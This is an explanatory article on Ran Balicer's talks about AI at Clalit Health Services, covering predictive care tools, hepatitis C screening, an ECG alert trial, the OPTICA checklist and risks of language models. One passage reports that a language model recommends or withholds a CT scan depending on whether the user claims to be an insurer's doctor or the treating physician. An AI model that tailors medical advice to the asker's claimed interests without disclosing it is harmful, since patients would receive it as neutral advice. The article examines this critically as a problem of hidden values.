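# Ran Balicer's talks on governing AI in health care and generative AI in medicine

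## Ran Balicer, Clalit and the AI systems behind the talks

Ran Balicer is an Israeli public health physician and the chief innovation officer of Clalit Health Services, a non-profit organisation that insures and treats about five million people, more than half of Israel's population. Since 2018 he has argued in talks, interviews and opinion pieces that health systems should bring well-tested AI into everyday care, and that newer generative tools such as ChatGPT require more caution than older methods. He also argues that leaving medicine unchanged does harm that few people measure. Most of his evidence comes from Clalit, where family doctors routinely see AI-based recommendations about their patients.

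Balicer is also Clalit's deputy director-general and heads its innovation division, so he is responsible for the tools he describes in public. One of them is OPTICA, a checklist for assessing AI products before and after they enter use. A World Health Organization report featured it in 2026, according to ynet Global's *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026). Balicer is the founding director of the Clalit Research Institute, which Clalit started in 2010. The abstract of a December 2016 talk, in Tel Aviv University's *Data-driven innovation in healthcare* (2017), describes the institute's mission as moving medical care from a "blind-guess intuitive and reactive art" towards a data-driven science that prevents disease.

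Balicer has been on the faculty of Ben-Gurion University since 2004. His biography in CHIP's *AI in healthcare*, a lecture page from a health informatics programme in Boston, adds that he chairs the Israeli Society for Quality in Healthcare and that from 2020 he chaired the expert team advising Israel's government on Covid-19. Ben-Gurion University's *The Doctor of the Future Is Already Here* describes him as a full professor who leads the health side of the university's AI initiative, which runs a course for senior health executives.

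In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General announced an advisory body on the risks, opportunities and international governance of AI, with Balicer as a member. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, including ministers, academics and executives from Microsoft, Google's parent company and OpenAI. Balicer is the only one whose listed post is at a health care provider.

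### Why Clalit is an unusual place to try this

Health coverage is mandatory in Israel, and four non-profit funds provide it. *Mortality during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, a 2024 comparison of Israel with Lombardy, describes the funds as both insurers and care providers, with members free to switch between them. The state pays each fund a set sum per member (capitation) instead of a fee per procedure.

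In *Our predictive algorithms close 250,000+ care gaps monthly*, a June 2026 interview with ICT&Health, Balicer stresses that Clalit does not depend on filling hospital beds and does well when its patients stay healthy. For example, if Clalit paid this year for tests and drugs that spared a patient dialysis in ten years, it would save the cost of the dialysis, provided the patient was still a member. A hospital that depends on fees would lose that income.

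Most Clalit members stay with the fund from year to year. *Incident gout and chronic Kidney Disease*, a 2019 study on Clalit data, puts annual turnover below 1%, as does *Adoption and Use of Telemedicine and Digital Health Services Among Older Adults* (2024). *A comprehensive descriptive assessment of obesity related chronic morbidity* (2020) gives an upper limit of 2%. At a steady 1% a year, about 90% of members would remain after a decade, and at 2%, about 82%. Nationally, 228,000 Israelis, roughly 2% of the population, changed funds in 2025, according to Hadar (2026) in *228 אלף ישראלים החליפו קופת חולים ב-2025*, published on the news site ynet. At either rate, a fund can expect to keep most of the people whose future illnesses it pays to prevent.

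Balicer sometimes overstates what capitation does. In CTech's *AI will save the humane aspects of medicine, not replace it* (2026), a write-up of a conference interview in New York, he describes it as a system that rewards medical institutions for patients' outcomes and health. But the fund is paid whether the member is well or ill. It gains from good health only by spending less, and it can also spend less by providing less care.

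Competition should limit that temptation, since unhappy members can leave. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* (2024) compares nine insurance systems, and Israel's is the only one where insurers do not compete on price, which leaves them to compete on quality. Yet in November 2026 the head of Clalit's community division called on the health ministry to publish data on medical quality so that the public could compare the funds, as Hadar reported. Without those data, people can judge waiting times and manners more easily than medical results.

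The four funds are also short of money. *Commodification of Healthcare* (2025) reports that public financing has not kept up with costs and puts the cumulative shortfall in their budgets at about 26%, or 5.4 billion US dollars. The shortfall gives them a strong reason to prevent expensive disease but leaves them less money to do it.

The other advantage is a central database that joins each person's hospital and clinic records, laboratory and imaging results, and prescriptions. Balicer dates Clalit's electronic records to the 1990s and says that by the end of 2009 it had at least a decade of them. That is fair, but *Incident gout* dates the central database to 1998 "with increasing comprehensiveness", and the obesity study says that all records have been electronic since 2002. A model that looks back 25 years therefore has less complete data for the earliest years.

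Regina Barzilay, a machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a similar case for Israel in The Media Line's *Israel Can Lead Medical AI Revolution Internationally, Says MIT Professor*. She argues that developers can test and spread AI tools with fewer obstacles when payer and provider are in one organisation. Barzilay also lectures on the executive course at Ben-Gurion University, so this is a colleague's endorsement, but her point about structure still holds. It also implies that Clalit's results may not carry over to a health system that earns its income from procedures or whose patients change insurer every few years.

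### Predictive models and generative AI

Balicer's position depends on distinguishing between two kinds of AI. A predictive model takes data about a patient, such as age, diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and estimates a risk, such as the chance of a hip fracture within a few years. Its developers fit it to past patients whose outcomes they know, then test it on other patients. If the model assigns a group of patients a 10% risk, about one in ten of them should go on to have the fracture, and anyone with access to the records can check whether they did.

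Generative AI produces new content. In these talks the term mostly means large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Their answers are much harder to score because they are open-ended. A model can also present a false statement as fact, an error known as a hallucination.

Clalit used the older kind in its response to Covid-19. The institute already had a model that estimated who would suffer severe complications from influenza. In early 2020 its researchers adapted the model with mortality data from Italy and China, the first countries to see deaths surge. That March, Clalit called 200,000 members it had identified as high-risk. Staff told them to stay at home and phone instead of coming to a clinic. Balicer recounts this in ICT&Health's *I see no legitimate rationale for delaying the digital transformation in healthcare* (2024)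 and says it saved many lives, though he offers no comparison with similar people who got no call.

Balicer wrote in *Responsible AI-driven healthcare* that Clalit's emphasis "from the beginning" was on machine learning that avoids the risk of hallucination. This makes the early choice sound a little more deliberate than it was, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2010. Balicer said in the June 2026 interview that Clalit was then using logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and calling it data mining or predictive analytics. Clalit faced a choice about generative AI only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *The algorithm will see you now*, an opinion piece from about 2023, Balicer advised waiting a few years before trying the chatbot on treatment decisions, because it tended towards guesswork.

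Predictive models also have faults, because they learn from past care, including its mistakes. Balicer gives the example that doctors misdiagnose heart disease in women more often than in men. A model trained on those diagnoses may repeat the pattern even if it invents no facts.

The technical boundary has also blurred. Balicer said in June 2026 that Clalit had moved to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, and that one of them can produce 1,200 predictions at a click. Large language models are foundation models too, so it is clearer to distinguish the systems by their output. Some produce a risk estimate or a specific recommendation that a doctor can check, while others produce free-flowing text. Clalit's work with Google may soon test this distinction too. In November 2026 the two joined to build a health assistant for Clalit's five million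 patients, according to Israel National News' *Google and Clalit to build AI health assistant for 5 million patients* (2026).

### How C-Pi works

The system Balicer talks about most is C-Pi (Clalit Proactive-Preventive Interventions), which shows general practitioners AI-based recommendations for their patients. In 2026 he also called it AI Pro. C-Pi is much newer than the "15 years" or "more than 17 years" of predictive work he cites. Clalit launched it for family doctors in 2023, according to AmCham Israel's *Healthcare Committee Meets Dr. Doron Netzer, CTO, Clalit HMO* (2023), but Balicer told The Jerusalem Post in an early interview that Clalit had been using it for two and a half years. Perhaps he was counting trial use. In an opinion piece from about 2023, he mentions three years of in-house development and more than 1,000 doctors. In another opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence*,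 he wrote that the platform was in over 1,500 clinics by 2024.

C-Pi identifies which patients a doctor should call in. Separate models estimate each patient's risk of events such as a fracture, a heart attack or severe influenza, and the platform combines the results into a ranked list for each doctor. Clalit sets aside paid hours every week for these appointments. C-Pi also finds care gaps, which are differences between the care a patient receives and the care that guidelines or models recommend.

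Balicer's favourite example belongs to the second job. In the fullest version, from June 2026, a patient with diabetes has a routine blood test. The result includes eGFR, the estimated glomerular filtration rate, which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. It has dropped below 30, a sign of severely reduced function. The doctor may not look at the result for three days, and may not remember even then that this patient takes a diabetes drug that is unsuitable at that level. (Balicer does not name the drug. Metformin, a very common one, fits the description.)

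That same night C-Pi reviews the patient's whole record, as it does for every patient. It connects the new result with the prescription, flags the likely onset of chronic kidney disease, and drafts a recommendation to change the drug, with suitable alternatives. The doctor sees all this and the medical reasoning on a single screen, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the doctor accepts, the patient gets a text message explaining that the doctor used AI to review the record and asking the patient to come in to discuss changing treatment.

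The details vary between tellings. In CTech's *Prof. Ran Balicer*, from a Tel Aviv conference in early 2026, the blood test is two weeks old, and Balicer says the system "operates autonomously". He means it prepares recommendations without prompting, since he says in the same answer that the doctor decides on the treatment. In the version from about 2023, the patient already has kidney failure and is missing a drug, and there is no text message.

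In this story, C-Pi mostly performs a safety check. Given complete and current records, a fixed rule can alert the doctor when a patient with an eGFR below 30 takes a certain drug, without forecasting anything. The 2024 interview supports this reading, since Balicer attributes the care-gap side of the platform to "carefully crafted clinical algorithms". Only the likely onset of chronic kidney disease resembles a prediction, and a single result can't settle that because doctors normally want to see reduced kidney function for at least three months before diagnosing the disease. This doesn't make the alert less useful to the patient, but it does make the kidney story weak evidence for the risk models, which need a different kind of test.

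Balicer said in 2024 that C-Pi generates about nine million recommendations a night for half a million members with diabetes. That comes to 18 per patient, and presumably most are repeats that reappear until somebody acts. Doctors accept only a small share of the recommendations. In June 2026, Balicer put the number accepted at more than 250,000 a month across all conditions.

### The record of the talks

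Balicer's own opinion pieces are the best guide to what he thinks. The two ICT&Health interviews are nearly as good because they print his answers at length, though ICT&Health uses the second to advertise its own conference. The two CTech interviews are shorter write-ups from events that the Israeli business paper Calcalist ran with Bank Leumi. The New York interview, which CTech dates to 11 May 2026, comes with a video.

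The blog post *Dr. House will yield to Deep Mind* quotes a passage from Balicer's 2018 TEDxTelAviv talk in which he predicts that machines will soon override clinical intuition and that the doctor's art will lie in the humane side of care. JNS's *At Tel Aviv University, AI moves from convenience to critical care* (2025) is a press report of a talk that December, and Technion's *Recorded Sessions from the AI & Health Day Symposium* offers the recording.

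The only source for Balicer's session at the 2026 conference of HIMSS, a health technology association, is Bashe's preview, *From AI Excitement to Execution*, which can't show what Balicer said on stage. ynet's *סימולציה של חמלה* (2026), whose title means "a simulation of compassion", covers a panel on how far AI should act on its own in medicine. Balicer moderated the panel, and ynet labels the item as marketing content made with Reboot, a forum where he is scientific director. This item too has a video.

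The CHIP lecture, subtitled "Dreams, hallucinations, and useful practices", and the Simons Foundation lecture *Algorithms and Fairness in Healthcare Practice* also have their own recording pages.

| Date | Appearance | Type of record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | TEDxTelAviv, "Medicine transformed: the algorithm will see you now" | Second-hand: a passage in a blog post | *Dr. House will yield to Deep Mind* |
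| 29 February 2024 | Interview on digital transformation | First-hand | ICT&Health |
| 2024 | Opinion piece on AI and mortality | First-hand | Balicer |
| December 2025 | AI and Health Day, Tel Aviv University | Press report; recording available | JNS |
| 29 December 2025 | National HealthTech AI Summit, which Balicer chaired | First-hand: his opinion piece after the event | Balicer |
| Early 2026 | Calcalist's Tech TLV | Interview write-up; event held with Bank Leumi | CTech |
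| 2026 | HIMSS conference | Preview only | Bashe |
| May 2026 | Mind the Tech New York | Interview write-up with video; event held with Bank Leumi | CTech |
| 1 June 2026 | Interview on predictive care | First-hand; outlet promotes its own conference | ICT&Health |
| 3 December 2026 | Panel on AI in medicine, with Balicer as moderator | Marketing content with video | ynet |

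## Proving that a clinical algorithm works and monitoring it in use

To argue that clinical AI works, Balicer cites evidence about detection, doctors' behaviour and patients' health. Clalit's hepatitis C model finds far more cases per test than ordinary screening. Clalit's doctors accept AI recommendations in large numbers every month. In a Taiwanese trial, fewer patients died when their doctors received AI alerts. Success in one of these areas doesn't guarantee success in the others. Any of these results can also weaken after a tool enters use, and Clalit's OPTICA checklist is meant to catch this.

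### Finding hepatitis C carriers

The hepatitis C virus can stay in the body for years without symptoms and eventually cause cirrhosis or liver cancer. Balicer says that drugs cure 98.8% of the people who take them, so the hard part is finding the carriers. He told ICT&Health that Clalit used to screen about 50,000 people a year and find 38 carriers. Its researchers then built a model that ranked members by risk, screened "the first 500 people on that list", and also found 38 carriers.

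That is 0.076% of the people tested in the first case and 7.6% in the second, a hundredfold increase. Balicer usually gives the second rate as "one in ten", though 38 in 500 is closer to one in 13.

The study behind these figures appeared in NEJM AI. Its lead author was Noa Dagan, who also discussed Clalit's models with Balicer on the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast episode *AI at the Frontlines* (2024). Dagan and colleagues trained several models on the records of 492,290 members whose hepatitis C status they knew. The best model, which combined many decision trees, ranked a random carrier above a random non-carrier about 95% of the time, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning model demonstrates superior screening efficiency for hepatitis C virus carriers*.

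Between August 2021 and November 2022, Clalit applied the model to 1.57 million members eligible for screening. It selected the 2,226 with the highest scores, about one in 700, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Incorporation of a machine learning model in hepatitis C virus screening*. (Balicer dates the model to 2017, but the training data run to May 2021, so this must be a later version.) The comparison group was screened under US guidelines, which recommend one test for every adult aged 18 to 79.

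| Group | Size | Active infection among those tested | Tests per infection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 0.1% of risk scores | 677 members | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Next 0.1% | 768 members | 6.9% | 14.5 |
| Next 0.1% | 781 members | 6.3% | 15.9 |
| Ordinary screening | 53,403 people tested | 0.1% | 1,029 |

Across the three high-risk groups, Clalit needed about ten tests to find one infection. The phrase "one in ten" probably comes from this figure, which fits it better than Balicer's own counts do. The study's rates are partly extrapolated, presumably because some people with antibodies never had the second test that confirms a current infection. Balicer's count of 38 may include only confirmed cases.

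The gain also depends heavily on how far down the list Clalit goes. The "hundredfold" figure is an average over a very small share of the population, and within it the model was 158 times as efficient as ordinary screening in the top group but only about 65 times as efficient in the third.

The outreach removed some of the most likely carriers from the ordinary screening group, which made ordinary screening look worse, but this can't explain much of the gap. If ordinary screening had found all 38 of the model's cases instead, its yield would have doubled to about 0.15%, and the model's yield would still be about 50 times as high.

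Yield has a more basic limit, because it counts only the people who take the test. Of the 677 members with the highest scores, 164 agreed to screening. If the other 513 carried the virus at the same rate, about 80 of them were carriers who went undetected. So Balicer's "first 500 people on that list" were probably the first 500 or so who agreed.

Most carriers will be further down the list. If the infection rate found in ordinary screening applied to all 1.57 million eligible members, about 1,500 of them had an active infection, and 38 cases would be roughly 2.5% of that total. The estimate is crude, but it shows how a model can have a very high yield and still leave nearly everyone with the disease undiagnosed.

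Sensitivity addresses this by measuring the share of all carriers that a screening programme would catch. In the historical data, testing the 5% of people at highest risk would have caught 67.6% of carriers. For Clalit's eligible members, that could mean about 78,000 tests instead of a few hundred, and the programme would still miss about a third of carriers.

*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-based screening Algorithm* (2025) describes another hepatitis C model and reports one positive result per six tests, with 79.4% of cases caught. Both figures look better than those for Clalit's model, but the two populations differ. The paper's data imply that about 2.7% of its patients had the infection, and a common disease is easier to find.

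Clalit's historical data may also have gaps, since the model was trained on people whose status was known. Leventer-Roberts, Dagan and colleagues, including Balicer, found lower testing rates among immigrants and people aged 45 to 54 in an earlier study of two million Clalit members, *Using population-level incidence of hepatitis C virus and immigration status*. A model may rank carriers from such groups badly, and the historical sensitivity figure would not fully reveal this.

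The result still holds despite these caveats. Hepatitis C is curable, so finding a carrier is worth much more than finding someone with an untreatable condition, and ten tests per case is cheap. But the study supports only the diagnostic part of Balicer's claim of "up to 100-fold (!)" improvements in "diagnostic and treatment capabilities".

### Recommendations that doctors accept

Clalit's evidence for C-Pi is mostly data on how much doctors use it. After the December 2025 summit, Balicer wrote that doctors adopt more than 100,000 recommendations each month. In early 2026 he told CTech that Clalit had "generated 100,000 AI-based recommendations" in January, and that a doctor had reviewed each one and decided whether to accept it.

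If the two figures describe the same thing, doctors accepted nearly every recommendation, which is hard to believe. The January figure is also far smaller than the nine million recommendations a night that Balicer cited in 2024 for diabetes alone. "Generated" may have been loose wording for "accepted", or it may have meant recommendations that doctors saw.

Balicer's June 2026 figure of 250,000 a month counts acceptances, but he told ICT&Health that these care gaps were "closed", and later in the interview he called them "cases". "Closed" overstates the result, because after the text message the patient may not come in, may refuse the new drug, or may stop taking it after a week.

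The rise from 100,000 to 250,000 is also hard to interpret. Doctors may have come to trust C-Pi more, but Clalit was also expanding it (Balicer said in early 2026 that mental health was being added). An acceptance rate would help, but calculating it requires the number of recommendations doctors saw and turned down. A comparison between similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the advice would be better still. For the kidney example, Clalit could count how many patients changed drugs within a month and how many later went to hospital.

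Balicer says that doctors, himself included, are hard to convince to accept a new tool, "and justifiably so", because new products have let them down too often. They want evidence that they can trust the tool and that it won't take up extra time. Besides setting aside paid hours, Clalit therefore had clinicians design the workflow and asked leading specialists in each field to validate the algorithms. Balicer advises other organisations to start with simple equations and move to more sophisticated models once they have built trust.

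He also warns against "pilotitis", his word for running pilot after pilot that leads nowhere. He thinks nobody should start a pilot without funding lined up for the next stage and a predefined test for reaching it. This is good advice for getting tools into use, but it means an organisation has committed itself before the results are in. Much then depends on how strict the test is and whether anyone can relax it later.

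Balicer attributes much of the doctors' trust to "explainable AI", meaning that C-Pi gives a reason for each recommendation. For a rule about kidney function and a drug, the reason can be the rule itself. The hepatitis C model is harder to explain. Clalit chose a combination of trees that scored 0.95 on the ranking measure over a single decision tree, which a doctor could follow branch by branch but which scored 0.87. Any short explanation on the doctor's screen therefore has to simplify the model. A plausible explanation can also persuade a doctor to accept bad advice, which is another reason not to treat acceptance as proof.

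### The Taiwanese trial

The strongest evidence Balicer cites on patient outcomes comes from outside Clalit. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues' *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of an algorithm that uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. Doctors in the intervention group received an AI report, with a warning if the patient's score exceeded a set threshold. About a tenth of emergency and ward patients scored that high. Doctors in the control group gave usual care without the alerts.

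Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, against 4.3% in the control group. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients, or a 17% reduction in the risk of death. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 30% reduction to a 1% reduction, so it only narrowly excluded no effect.

The trial was still a landmark. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had made mortality the main outcome. Most had measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found a polyp.

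Balicer wrote about the trial the week it came out and called it "unequivocal" proof that AI can reduce mortality. He ended by describing an intervention "that reduces mortality up to 14-fold". That number comes from cardiac deaths among the patients with high-risk ECGs, which fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.07, and 1 divided by 0.07 is about 14. The same calculation for all deaths in the whole trial gives a 1.2-fold reduction.

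The 14-fold reduction in cardiac deaths is also based on very few deaths. If a tenth of the patients were high-risk, each arm had about 800 of them, with roughly 19 cardiac deaths in one arm and two in the other. The confidence interval runs from less than a twofold reduction to a hundredfold one. Deaths from any cause in the high-risk group fell by a much more ordinary 31%.

Balicer does say earlier in the piece that the 1-in-500 and 1-in-40 figures are for cardiac deaths in a subgroup, and that overall mortality fell "at a more modest rate". But most readers will remember the figure of 14, and he also gives the period as 30 days instead of 90.

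The researchers do not know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. High-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, which suggests that the alerts made doctors act sooner. Balicer rightly warned that the alerts could fill up intensive care units, and that doctors who get too many false alarms may start ignoring them. The researchers' institution has licensed the algorithm to the computer manufacturer Quanta, and thirteen of the authors may benefit financially from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

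In another randomised trial, AI alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, led to more diagnoses and more anticoagulant prescriptions from non-cardiologists. Rates of stroke and death did not differ significantly between the groups, though a longer or larger trial might have found a difference. Outcomes need to be tested separately because counting accepted recommendations would have made this tool look clearly successful.

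In the same 2024 piece, Balicer predicted that reading ECGs or scans without AI would "soon" be "considered inappropriate clinical conduct". The Taiwanese trial only partly supports this. Its algorithm estimated the risk of death, which is not what a doctor normally reads an ECG for, and the trial did not test whether doctors without AI miss heart attacks or rhythm disorders. Before calling unaided reading inappropriate, one would want trials in more than one health system showing that it leads to worse care for the particular diagnosis.

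The forecast is proving more accurate about habits. Balicer said in June 2026 that it was "almost impossible" to have imaging at Clalit without some automated decision support. Nearly two-thirds of countries in the World Health Organization's European region already use AI in diagnostics, according to a speech in UNRIC's *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*.

*Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), Latest Health News' summary of a WHO policy brief from November, describes legal uncertainty over whether the manufacturer, the clinician or the organisation is responsible when AI contributes to a decision. Until the law settles this, a doctor could face legal trouble for following a bad alert as easily as for working without alerts.

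### OPTICA and the problem of drift

Even a good trial tests a tool at one time and in one place. A model's accuracy can change when the data, equipment or workflow around it changes, which is known as drift. Balicer says that a model can perform excellently at launch and behave very differently a year later "even though nobody intentionally modified it".

Clalit evaluates AI tools with OPTICA, a checklist of 77 items in 13 sections, which ynet Global groups into four areas: clinical suitability, data, development and performance, and plans for deployment and monitoring. Five kinds of stakeholder have to take part, from the clinical expert to the person responsible for AI infrastructure. Balicer says "up to 77 items", so presumably some don't apply to every product. He also says every AI tool at Clalit goes through OPTICA, whether Clalit built it or bought it.

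Suppose Clalit is considering software that marks possible fractures on hand X-rays, like the tool its emergency departments now use. The clinical expert would first ask which patients it is for and whether missed fractures are a real problem there. The next questions are about the data, because the published accuracy may not hold if the developer trained the model on adults and the department also treats children, or if the department uses a different make of X-ray machine. Clalit would then run the software on its own past X-rays and compare the results with the radiologists' conclusions. Before launch, somebody has to decide where the mark appears on the doctor's screen, who monitors the error rate, and how high it must get before Clalit switches the tool off.

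A year later the hospital upgrades its X-ray equipment. The new images have different contrast, and the share of fractures that the software catches falls from, say, 90% to 80%, so it misses twice as many. The software has not changed and gives no error message. Doctors who have got used to it may look less carefully at unmarked images, so patients could be worse off than if the doctors had never had the tool. To detect the drop, Clalit would have to repeat the comparison with radiologists' conclusions on images from the new machine.

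Clalit uses a platform from the Israeli company Aidoc to run imaging algorithms from several vendors. A WHO report used this arrangement as a case study and, according to ynet Global, stressed monitoring after every equipment upgrade and the need for named clinicians to take responsibility.

Preventive models are harder to monitor. If C-Pi identifies people likely to break a hip and their doctors treat them well, fewer will break a hip, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. The hepatitis C model has a similar problem. Each carrier Clalit cures leaves the pool, so the yield should fall as the programme succeeds. Someone who watches only the raw numbers could confuse good results with drift.

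### Who checks Clalit's checks

Balicer calls OPTICA an "internal regulatory framework" and offers it as an example of how regulation, "when done thoughtfully, enables progress rather than blocking it". This is plausible, because a doctor who knows that someone has tested a tool locally has more reason to use it, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can prepare for them. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* reports a similar conclusion from a WHO discussion with participants from 105 countries, that health systems should measure progress by their readiness to govern AI rather than by how fast they deploy it.

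But "regulatory" overstates OPTICA's role. A regulator is normally independent of the organisation it regulates and can make it stop. With OPTICA, Clalit assesses tools that Clalit built, and Balicer heads the division that promotes them. Even if the people filling in the checklist are honest, they may share their colleagues' blind spots or be reluctant to fail a project those colleagues have spent years on.

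The *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025) from CHAI, a US coalition on health AI, also starts with self-review, but CHAI designed the answers for use in an independent review too. Clalit could do the same with OPTICA. It has already opened some of its work to outside scrutiny by publishing OPTICA and the hepatitis C study in NEJM AI, but peer review of a paper is much narrower than an audit of a tool in daily use.

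The WHO report's coverage of OPTICA is not an audit either. The report, listed as *Bridging theory and practice* in WHO/Europe's *Data and digital health*, comes from a working group of an initiative with outside partners that began in June 2024. It covers 11 case studies and, according to ynet Global, presents OPTICA as one of four leading approaches. The outlet's headline overstates this as a "global healthcare benchmark". Jewish News' *WHO names Israeli healthcare AI model among the world's leading approaches* is more careful and attributes the hundredfold hepatitis C figure to Clalit.

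Evidence that OPTICA prevents harm would settle the matter. Balicer says that Clalit has case studies in which changes in data or workflow "completely transformed" a model's accuracy, which is good evidence that drift happens. It would be more useful to know how many tools have failed the checklist, how many Clalit has withdrawn after launch, and how long each problem lasted before anyone noticed. Balicer gives none of these figures in his 2026 interviews and opinion pieces. Without them, outsiders can hardly tell whether the checklist is thorough or lets everything through.

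Smaller providers face a more practical difficulty. Clalit has its own research institute and an innovation division, while a rural hospital may have one person looking after all its computers. Balicer advises such places to begin with reliable data and simple tools, and to confirm that any product "performs as advertised" on their own patients before they commit to it. That check takes the most resources, because it requires past cases with known outcomes and someone who can analyse them. For a rare condition, a small hospital may not have enough cases to detect even a large drop in accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025) proposes that outside organisations help with training, monitoring, local governance and evidence. If one such organisation served many small hospitals, it could pool their cases, and it would not be evaluating its own product.

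## Language models in medicine: errors, hidden values and autonomy

Trials and checklists such as OPTICA work best on tools that give a doctor a single score or recommendation. But language models will answer almost any question, and Balicer raises three concerns about them in his talks. Their answers may be false. Their advice may be factually sound but rest on values the patient doesn't share. And he expects them to start advising patients soon without a doctor in between. Solving one of these problems wouldn't solve the others. For example, a model that never invented a fact could still favour cheap treatment, and a doctor checking only for factual errors would miss that preference.

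### False answers

In his New York interview with CTech, Balicer called "delusions", presumably meaning hallucinations, a matter of life and death in health care. After the December 2025 summit, he wrote about lawyers fined because AI had made up citations in their briefs, and argued that medicine has far less room for error. In Ben-Gurion University's profile, he also names bias and inconsistent answers as unsolved problems. He says very few AI systems have gone through rigorous evaluation by accepted medical standards.

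The complaint that language models are inconsistent now looks weaker, partly because of a study Balicer co-wrote. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put the same medical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. However, these were ethical dilemmas with no correct answer, and a model can also make the same factual mistake consistently.

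Published figures on hallucination go out of date quickly. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Newer models have since replaced them, so the paper's results can't show how often current models hallucinate.

A subtler kind of error may last longer. Marinka Zitnik, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and colleagues describe "contextual errors", according to TUN's *Why Most Medical AI Fails in Clinics*. These answers sound reasonable and may even be technically correct, but are wrong for the particular patient. For example, if a doctor asks for the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, metformin is a good answer for most patients and would pass a check against a textbook, but it is a bad answer for the patient in Balicer's kidney story.

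Zitnik calls this a limitation of all the types of medical AI that the field is developing, so it doesn't separate generative from predictive tools as neatly as Balicer does. C-Pi's advantage in this case is that it has the whole patient record, while a chatbot has only what the doctor types. That advantage is shrinking. A senior doctor at Sheba, a large Israeli hospital, said in November that Sheba and Ichilov, another large hospital, were connecting such tools securely to patients' files, as Hadar (2026), in *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI*, reported. (The title means "first interpret it yourselves, then turn to AI".)

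Clinicians seem to share Balicer's caution without acting on it much. About seven in ten of the 519 clinicians in epocrates' *Survey* (2026) used AI at work, and most did not trust its outputs. Epocrates makes a medical reference app, and its survey measured clinicians' opinions of the outputs rather than how often the outputs were wrong.

A trial like the Taiwanese one, but with a current language model, would be more useful. C-Pi has not passed such a trial either, but Clalit can at least check C-Pi's risk estimates against what happens to patients. That ability to check is the best reason for considering generative AI less ready, and it doesn't depend on how often the latest model hallucinates.

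### The insurer's doctor and the CT scan

In New York Balicer also described a "less talked about problem", which he calls alignment. A language model asked whether to perform a CT scan may answer no if the user claims to be an insurance company's doctor, but yes if the user claims to be the treating physician. He concluded that models are "code-embedded opinions" rather than objective judges.

Bashe credits Balicer with a smoother version, "Algorithms are opinions embedded in code". The line is from Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She used it in a TED talk featured in Naked Capitalism's *Data Scientist Cathy O'Neil* (2017). One of her examples is hiring, where an algorithm trained on a company's past successes can repeat the biases behind them.

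Anyone who builds an algorithm has to choose what it should estimate, which data to use and which errors matter most, and reasonable people can disagree about all of these. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that even eGFR, the kidney measure in Balicer's favourite story, involves such choices. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the equation for whether the patient was Black, to make the estimate more accurate. Hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended an equation without race. More data could not have settled how much accuracy to give up for fairer access.

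Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, co-wrote that paper, and the insurer Balicer mentions probably comes from it. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy whose growth hormone level peaked at 8 ng/L, which is below the normal level in the United States (10) but above the normal level in many other countries (7). They told the model to answer as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. According to *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), the model weighed risks and benefits differently depending on its role.

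The person asking typed in the values in this example, so that person knows what they are. Yu and colleagues call it desirable that users can adjust a model in this way. An insurer's doctor may also have a legitimate reason to ask a different question, such as whether a scan is likely to change the treatment. Harm arises when the patient or the treating doctor receives the answer as neutral medical advice without knowing which role the model was given.

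This applies to Clalit more directly than Balicer acknowledges. Clalit is both insurer and provider, so it could write both versions of the prompt, and capitation gives it a reason to avoid expensive scans. In the same interview Balicer says OPTICA lets Clalit test whether tools are "aligned with our values". A patient might want to know whether "our" refers to the doctor, the insurer or the patient.

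### A label for values

Balicer and Kohane propose a response to this in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), an NEJM AI paper with Balicer as second author. Kohane led the work as part of a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises the paper. Its opening case resembles the CT example. A 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges per procedure recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests physiotherapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation.

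The paper proposes giving each clinical AI tool a "Values In the Model" label. Evaluators would run the tool on a large library of cases in which values conflict, then compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. The label might show that a tool usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients. Developers would have to disclose any deliberate tuning, such as training a model to recommend more procedures. The summary also mentions disclosing whether a system "prompted for capitation is prone to cost cutting", which is the disclosure most relevant to Clalit.

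Training on more patient records would not remove the need for a label, since a hospital's records also reflect what it earned money from.

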